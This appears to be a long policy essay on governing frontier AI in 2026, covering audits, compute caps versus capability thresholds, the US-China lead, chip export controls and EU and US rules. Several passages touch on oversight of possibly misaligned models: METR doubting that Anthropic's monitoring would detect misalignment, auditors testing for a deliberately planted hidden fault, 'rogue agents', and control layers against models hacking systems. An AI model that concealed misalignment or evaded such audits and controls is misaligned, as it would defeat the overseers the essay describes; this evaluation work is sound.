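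The results also go out of date because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

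In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, one of the companies that has worked hardest on such reports. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It gave less weight to their training and the company's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker.

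METR's reasoning is a problem for any rule with a capability threshold. Below the threshold, a regulator can be reassured by what the model cannot do. Above it, the developer has to show that training and safeguards will keep a dangerous model from doing harm, and METR found the evidence weakest on that point. Tests can still give good evidence that a model is able to do something, such as break into a browser, but they give much weaker evidence that it will always behave well.

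### Limiting research instead of judging models

The AI Futures Project draws a more radical conclusion. It would limit how much computing a company may use to make models more capable, instead of making the pace of development depend on whether each model is safe enough.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains why the group dislikes the usual approach, which requires a company to make a convincing argument, or safety case, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would be making disputed judgments under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and could approve dangerous work that then continues.

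Westover also thinks such a rule acts too late. A thief could steal a company's methods before the company deployed anything dangerous. A company might avoid tests in which its model could misbehave, because a bad result could stop its work. And a promise to stop later gives other countries little proof that the company is serious. Westover accepts that safety cases could also do harm by stopping a company for so long that a hostile country builds powerful AI first.

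Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a limit could work. A company would record and categorize every job on its AI chips, an independent auditor would check the records, and the company would publish the totals. In one of their examples, a company cuts the share of its computing spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and checks for misuse also grow. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. They do not think a year would be enough, and would use it to arrange something more lasting.

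A cap avoids the need to judge whether a model is safe, but it requires deciding what counts as capability research, which is also difficult. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the easiest definition to enforce would count all of a company's work, but that this would leave no computing for safety research or customers. They propose a narrower definition and would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let real capability research go uncounted. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version of their accounting would fail against companies determined to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing,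 a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%.

A percentage cap drifts, just as a compute threshold does. If a company's total computing quadruples, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, which is almost what the company in the example spent on research before the cap. To avoid this, Westover suggests tying the limit to what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

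Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether safety work has to take computing from capability research. In his economic model, a laboratory can instead use computing that would otherwise serve customers. If development at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, this shift, with most of the extra safety work done early, would reduce the chance to 51%. A 25% chance would fall to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. But the regulator in his model limits how long any new capability can be delayed, so the model does not cover the many years of delay that Lifland wants, and it is a better argument against modest caps than against long ones.

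### Why Amodei prefers capability thresholds

Amodei also wants to slow development, but by blocking models that pass a capability threshold before their safety has caught up. Lifland lists this among his group's disagreements with Amodei. In September Amodei described pacing as ensuring that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models". On that view, the right speed depends on how well the safety work is going, so a company must wait until it has done that work.

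A fixed cap would restrain a careful laboratory as much as a careless one, and it would still allow a dangerous model if a company could build one with 15% of its computing power. It could also restrain a small company more than a large one. A laboratory with ten times its rival's computing power would do more than twice as much capability research with 15% of it as the rival did with 64% of its own.

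Amodei's rule would be better if evaluators could reliably tell when safety had caught up with capability, because it would slow companies only when there was a reason to. METR's review suggests that evaluators cannot do this yet, which favors a cap for now, provided auditors can verify it. Counting chips and hours is easier than judging a model's intentions, although deciding which hours count also takes judgment.

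The two sides need many of the same tools. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a government needs verified records of computing to enforce nearly any limit on AI research, including a rule that delays internal use of a new model. Without those records, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), which Lifland helped write, rates caps as similar to such delays or slightly better, and describes using both as ideal. Caps slow research immediately, while delays have longer-lasting benefits. The post was partly a response to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who prefers to block companies from using new models internally.

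*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that combines compute and spending thresholds. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 8, 2026. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing that the largest developers could use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is still a filter, but spending mainly determines which developers are covered, and nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organizations.

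### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could check the compute filter directly by running the same tests for dangerous abilities on models above and below the threshold. The filter would be working if 200 models below 10^25 FLOP all failed tests that the largest models passed. If ten of the 200 passed, the filter would be missing dangerous models, and the results would show whether their abilities came from distillation, fine-tuning or extra computing at the time of use. Testers would have to give each model many attempts, because attackers would also try many times.

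Evidence on capability thresholds would have to come from testing the evaluators. Two teams could assess the same model independently, and officials could compare their conclusions. A developer could also train a hidden fault into a model and see how many teams found it. If most of them did, a passing result from those teams would be evidence that a model had no such fault, and Amodei's approach would be much easier to defend. If they often missed it, a government that relied on their approval would be approving models without knowing whether they had such faults.

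A trial would provide the missing evidence on research caps. One company could cut capability research to 15% of its computing for six months, with auditors inside to check the records, and compare its progress with its earlier forecast. If progress barely slowed, because researchers dropped their least useful experiments first or found more efficient methods, Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay would be too optimistic.

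## Whether safety duties would cost a country its lead

Even if a threshold picked out exactly the right models, the safety duties on those models might still take long enough to cost a country its lead. How much delay a country can absorb depends on the size of that lead. People usually give both the delay and the lead in months, which makes them look easier to compare than they are.

### What paperwork costs

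There are few reliable estimates of what frontier duties cost a developer, but a rough calculation gives the scale. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If one of them employed 100 people at $500,000 each to write reports, work with auditors and answer regulators, it would spend $50 million a year, or 1.5% of the smallest budget in the tier. If research slowed in proportion, the company would lose five or six days a year.

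A smaller developer would lose more if it needed nearly as many people as a larger one. The bill's middle tier starts at $1 billion of spending over three years. A company at that level with 50 such employees would spend 7.5% of its AI budget on them and lose about 27 days a year. In the EU, a training run above the threshold can cost tens of millions of dollars. If a start-up spent $50 million on a run and $1 million on compliance, compliance would add 2% to the cost of the run.

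These staff numbers are guesses. Compliance also takes more than money, because a good report on a model's dangerous abilities needs time from researchers who know the model well, and they are harder to replace than lawyers. But even with 1,000 compliance staff, the company in the top tier would lose less than two months a year.

Reporting duties also allow research to continue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that met all of them on time would have to stop a training run only if the government issued an emergency order.

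### What testing before release costs

A required test before release delays a product, but not necessarily the research behind the next one. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and each one must now spend 30 days with government testers. Customers get every model 30 days late, but the delay does not build up, because researchers can start on the next model while the testers work. After five years, the company's releases are still only 30 days late. The company also loses some early sales, which might have paid for more chips.

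Two voluntary delays from 2026 give an idea of how long safety precautions could delay a release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with restricted access and released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical threshold. The companies might not have released these models immediately anyway, so the extra caution probably added less time than these figures.

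Delaying a model's release can also slow rivals, because laboratories that train their models on the answers of American models cannot start copying a new one until they can use it.

### What limits on development cost

Rules that restrict research itself can shrink a country's lead much more. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such rules with its forecasting model, which simulates how quickly AI automates AI research. The group tracks when AI could fully automate that research and when it could automate nearly all white-collar work.

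| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar work |
| Cap of 15% of computing on capability research | About a year to the start of explosive self-improvement |

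Lifland gives the estimates for the waits and the pretraining delay, and Larsen and Dean give the figure for the cap. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns from its largest body of data. Delaying it by six weeks barely matters in the forecast because the later run can use what researchers find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The waits delay the later milestone more because a company has to wait again for each new model along the way.

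These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The 60- to 90-day estimate assumes a January 2027 start and the generous coverage of every small improvement. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has some reason to think his proposal would do too little. If AI helps with research less than the forecast assumes, the expected delays would be even shorter.

A delay can reduce a company's lead much more than its country's. Under the pretraining estimate, Anthropic may lose six weeks to OpenAI and Google by starting its next run late, but America loses much less because the other two companies keep going. A law that bound all three would remove that protection for America's lead.

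### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. The gap on a given day is the time since the leading American model last scored the same as, or worse than, the best Chinese model available that day. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, which made a gap of 14 months.

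By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025. The gap grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it shrinks suddenly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it by mid-December, so the gap was then about eight months and still growing.

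The US government got a similar result when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Another comparison by Epoch AI suggested a smaller gap, with the best models that anyone can download trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models can be downloaded.

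Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional view that the gap was six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

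That view had changed by late September, when Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). In early December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur Qi (2026) asks whether the American lead reflects only release dates or a lasting change.

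### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests contain, and supporters of either view can quote a true result. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on a ranking of web design skills based on people's preferences, while Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631. The same article described Kimi as far behind on a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which it solved about 39%. On 35 tests whose results Moonshot itself published, Kimi beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Fable 5 in 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

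Hacking ability may be the better guide for anyone worried about national security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi significantly below the latest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model learns skills from another model's answers, and American companies try to block answers that would help an attacker, so a model distilled from theirs may learn less about hacking.

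Some analysts give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The December scores of 65 and 47 give a gap of 28%. China did not fall that far behind in two months. The American companies had newer models by December, but the figures also come from different tests. Artificial Analysis had added harder reasoning problems and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Qi points out that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. On an easier test, models of different ability get similar scores.

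Release dates can also give a misleading picture of the gap. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from spring 2026, compared Kimi K2.6, released in April, with a slightly lower-scoring Claude model released in February, which suggests a gap of under two months. But the commenter added that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and thought this alone put the true gap at about six months. A law that delays releases would narrow the gap between released models but leave much of the gap between internal ones.

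Six or seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead, though the evidence allows anything from a few weeks to most of a year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI's capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a model seven months ahead is about twice as capable at software and 2.6 times as capable at hacking.

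### The gap in computing power

America's advantage over China is much larger in computing than in models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Parrack estimated America's overall computing advantage over China at about nine to one.

A laboratory with a tenth of the compute should be much more than seven months behind. Pistillo and colleagues' figures suggest that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, and at that rate they take about 30 months to make up a factor of ten. Chinese laboratories must be closing most of that gap in other ways. They may have better methods than average, put more of their compute into a single model, or learn from American models through distillation. The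 first two advantages would survive an American slowdown, but the gains from distillation would shrink or stop.

China is even further behind in producing its own chips. In December 2025 Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that companies produced probably a hundred times as many of them. Multiplying those figures gives about 400 times as much new computing power. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls. Even if 400 is too high, the contrast with Parrack's figure makes sense, because Chinese companies have got much of their computing power from American-designed chips, by buying them, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

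### How chip controls change the sum

Because of that dependence, chip controls could slow China down and so lengthen the lead, as Amodei and IFP both want.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. On December 2, 2025, Chhabra urged the government not to let China buy chips like Nvidia's H200. Six days later, President Trump announced that China could buy them. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 let the Commerce Department review such exports case by case, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

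In November 2026 policy tightened again. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by renting chips in other countries. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works:

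- Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles.
- Data centers that share work over a network can count as one, so an operator cannot simply spread a customer's chips over several buildings.
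- Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

Twelve million units is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Even at full speed, that many chips would need around five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26, and real training runs are slower. A Chinese start-up could therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest product, but not for a frontier model.

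The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but the first reports suggest it matters. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Zhipu (Z.AI) had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving defenses against distillation, and thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

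Moonshot's expectation allows a rough estimate of how much the controls could add to the American lead. Its newest model is three months old on average if releases come six months apart, and six months old if they come a year apart. So even if each new model arrived as close to the American frontier as before, the average gap would grow by three months, and by more if a lack of computing power also made the models worse. But the estimate depends on a complete cutoff and on unnamed sources, and it covers only one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese laboratories able to change the economics of AI, so another might release competitive models even if Moonshot slowed down.

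### Do controls make China more self-reliant?

Critics of chip controls argue that the controls give China a stronger reason to make the chips it can no longer buy. Chinese chipmakers that had to compete with Nvidia now have customers who cannot go elsewhere, and whose purchases fund the development of better chips. Laboratories that are short of chips also learn to use them more efficiently. Z.AI claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Qi credits earlier Chinese progress to similarly efficient methods, and thinks that American efforts to stop the spread of AI capabilities will push Chinese companies toward original methods.

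Chhabra replies that China's government was already seeking independence from foreign suppliers and would continue whatever the United States sold it. In this view, American chips only give Chinese industry more time to catch up. Chhabra also points out that China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity without a type of machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that China cannot legally buy.

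Both arguments can be right over different periods. A new data center rule can delay a training run next spring, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. Controls therefore make more sense to people who think the next two or three years will decide the race. People who expect the competition to last decades have more reason to worry about what China will build in that time. Supporters of a short slowdown are mostly in the first group, so the self-reliance argument weakens their case less than the case for controls in general.

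### Two duties compared with the lead

If America led China by seven months, it could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models in capability research and still stay ahead. Even if the wait delayed fully automated AI research by two months and China did not slow down at all, America would keep five months of its lead, so the duty fits within it. The margin would be smaller for the later milestone, where a five-month delay would leave a lead of only two months.

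A 15% cap on capability research does not fit. It would delay American developers by about a year and leave them five months behind.

But the subtraction assumes that China would keep the same pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would slow down, because it would have less to copy or steal. If each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month, or if chip controls slowed China by another three months, the US would lose less of its lead than the subtraction implies.

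| Assumption | Lead left after the wait | Lead left after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| China does not slow down | 5 months | −5 months |
| Chip controls slow China by 3 months | 8 months | −2 months |
| Half the American delay also affects China | 6 months | 1 month |
| Both | 9 months | 4 months |

Without extra controls, the cap would use up the whole lead unless at least 42% of the delay also affected China. Nobody has measured this share. It probably rises as the gap closes, because a laboratory that has caught up has nobody ahead of it to copy. GLM-5.5's delay suggests the share is more than zero, but one late model is not enough to tell whether it is 10% or 50%.

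The answer also depends on how large America's lead was. If it was a couple of weeks, as Fedasiuk said in July, even the 60- to 90-day wait would have put America behind, but the paperwork could still have been finished within that lead.

Another problem with the comparison is that the measured gaps are between models people can test today, whereas the estimated delays concern events that may be years away. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect fully automated AI research by 2028, while in a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of the research tasks by 2032. The lead could be much larger or smaller than seven months by then. If AI is improving several times faster at that point, each month of lead will mean a larger gap in ability than it does now.

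### Is the best model the lead that matters?

A country can have the best models and still not get the most out of AI, and China has other advantages. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It has more than twice the manufacturing and defense production of the United States and over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity.

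Some limits on research could even help a country put AI to use, if companies shifted computing power from research to serving customers. A hospital or shipyard short of AI services would gain from that sooner than from a stronger model next year. Companies would still lose something, because customers tend to prefer the strongest model available.

A lead in AI models matters most when being first to have an ability gives an advantage, as with finding software flaws before an enemy does, or if AI soon starts to speed up AI research.

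A country can also lose its lead through theft. Fist and colleagues expect the weights of internal models to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI takes over more research. Suppose a security rule delays American developers by two weeks and lowers the chance that China steals a leading model by ten percentage points. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the rule saves about three weeks of the lead on average, which is more than the two-week delay. A thief without enough chips to run the model widely would gain less, but the rule would still save more time than it takes if a theft would erase more than about four and a half months of the lead.

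## Whether governments have changed their rules because of rivals

A government that fears falling behind may weaken its rules even if they would have burdened its developers very little. The best evidence of this is which rules governments changed, when they changed them and which companies they spared. Officials' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a race with a foreign power is a convenient argument for people who already dislike regulation.

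### Two predictions about competing governments

One theory predicts that governments competing for companies will weaken their rules, a process critics call a race to the bottom. The standard example is Delaware, a small state where most of the largest American corporations are registered, partly because managers like its company law. If AI developers can move, each government has a reason to ask slightly less of them than its neighbors do.

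In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how one government's strict rules can lead others to tighten theirs. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and its market was too big for carmakers to give up, so they built cleaner cars. Other states then adopted similar limits. A company that has already paid to meet a strict rule has a reason to want its competitors to face the same rule.

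The legal scholar Anu Bradford later applied this idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. In Bradford's account, a government can spread its rules abroad if it has a large market, enough expertise to enforce the rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, and following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for companies than making a separate version for each market.

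Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted such an effect for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a *de facto* effect, where companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, where other governments copy the law. The EU's data protection law had produced both. They expected parts of the EU's AI rules to do the same, and thought Europe would have more influence than the United States or China.

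The *de facto* effect should be strongest for rules about models. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer usually sells the same one everywhere. If it spends $30 million testing the model for the European Commission, American customers get the tested model at no extra cost. A company that sells hiring software can more easily make a separate European version.

A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable. The following year, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

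### The European Union delayed one set of rules and kept the other

In 2026 the EU postponed its use-based rules for high-risk AI but began enforcing its rules for the most capable models on time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It delayed the rules for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

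On June 2, 2026, two European Parliament committees approved the deal to make the change, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported. The full Parliament passed it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the member states adopted it on June 29. The Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as May 29, which cannot be right because it is earlier than all three votes, so "May" may be a slip for "June". The regulation is dated July 8. The EU published it on July 24, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the high-risk rules would have started.

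Legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that they delayed the rules because the technical standards explaining how to comply, and the national authorities companies would answer to, were both late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, so keeping the original date would have required companies to meet rules that nobody had yet explained in detail.

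Marilena Raouna, who spoke for the member states, called the law a step toward "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The statement traces the EU's wider campaign to simplify its laws back to Draghi's report on competitiveness and a similar one by Enrico Letta. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the original proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

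Some of the pressure came from Washington. Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (November 2025) reported that the Commission was considering a delay after sustained lobbying by businesses and the Trump administration. PYMNTS reported that Trump had threatened steep tariffs on countries whose technology rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with his administration on changes to the AI Act. A government that relaxes its AI rules to avoid tariffs on cars is protecting its carmakers, which is different from trying to win a technological race.

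Missing standards could explain the delay but not its full length. The Commission proposed to start the rules once the standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators dropped that link and made those dates fixed. This gave companies a date to plan around, but also the longest delay in the proposal, even if the standards arrived early.

Competitiveness can also explain why the EU eased the high-risk rules but not those for the top tier of models. Thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers would have had to follow the high-risk rules, while the model rules fall mostly on American companies. But a government that cared only about whether companies could comply would have made the same choice, since model developers already had the Code of Practice to follow.

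The regulation also made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. It put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or an affiliate. Raposo, who wanted much deeper cuts to the high-risk rules, concluded that the EU had only gained time. The EU relaxed some rules partly to compete, but it did not relax those for the most powerful models.

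### Washington cites the race, and the states legislate anyway

American officials cite the race more openly. On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's reporting rules for large training runs, Trump signed the White House order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he called the revoked policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy, though he did not name China.

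The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, which accused him of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. The revocation came on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed American investors, but a Republican president would probably have revoked the order whatever Chinese companies did that winter.

The January order also called for an action plan, which the administration published in July under the title *Winning the Race*. It recommended removing regulations that hold up AI, considering a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, and having federal experts test frontier models for national security risks. The plan therefore addressed some safety risks despite its focus on winning, but it put no new duties on developers.

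The administration's allies in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and failed both times. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in that summer's budget bill, which senators removed by 99 votes to 1 despite the Commerce Committee's warning about losing to China. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the second attempt, which Republicans made in the fall.

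Trump then acted without Congress by signing the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. He wrote in it that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also gave three reasons unrelated to foreign rivals: that fifty sets of state rules would be hard for start-ups to follow, that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models, and that some were regulating business outside their borders.

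The order told federal agencies to:

- set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court
- publish a list of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy
- withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, as far as federal law allows
- consider attaching similar conditions to other grants
- consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones
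- draft a bill for Congress to preempt state laws, except on subjects such as child safety and the state's own use of AI

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost money. Farmer, a lawyer at Wilson Elser, points out that this legal mechanism differs from the moratorium Congress had rejected and would probably lead to case-by-case litigation. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

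New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois has since passed its own law. The administration presented a legislative framework in March 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but by early December Congress had not enacted a law preempting state AI rules.

The different choices made by California, New York and the federal government are useful evidence because all three face the same Chinese competitors. If foreign rivalry decided what governments do, they should have chosen similarly. California had more reason than most to be careful about regulating, since many of the leading developers are based there. Rivalry did not stop the two states from passing their laws, though it may have helped make them mild, as Newsom signed SB 53 only after vetoing a stricter bill.

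### How 90 days became 30

The clearest case of an American safety measure being scaled back because of the race involved voluntary testing. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The White House was also drafting an order to extend this early access. Trump was due to sign it in front of industry executives on May 21, but called off the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

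Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It asks developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Here the president named the rival, rejected the draft and signed a weaker version within two weeks. Lobbying is also a plausible cause. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the shorter review period "the AI industry's latest victory" in its campaign against heavier oversight. The two explanations overlap, because lobbyists can get a shorter review by telling the president that a longer one would help China.

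The global race did not persuade Trump to drop the idea of reviewing AI models. His administration had spent a year attacking AI regulation, but after Claude Mythos Preview it was asking companies for a month's early access to their best models. It did not publish the details. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked Trump in September to publish the framework his officials were using for these reviews.

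### The turn of autumn 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents that summer gave American politicians a reason to act as vivid as the race with China. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test AI systems. The senators wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

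Republican leaders objected by pointing to the race with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would impose a moratorium, so his objection applies much better to the Sanders bill, which had far less chance of passing.

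Other obstacles in Congress had little to do with China. Roll Call reported that preemption made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, and that Senator Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. The House then left for six weeks. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though far fewer people worry about a race in that area, so a race is not needed to explain its failure to pass an AI law.

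In a September 14 post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that President Xi Jinping had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI".

Two weeks later he brought the heads of the industry to the White House to sign a safety agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train frontier models:

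1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking systems it was not meant to enter.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

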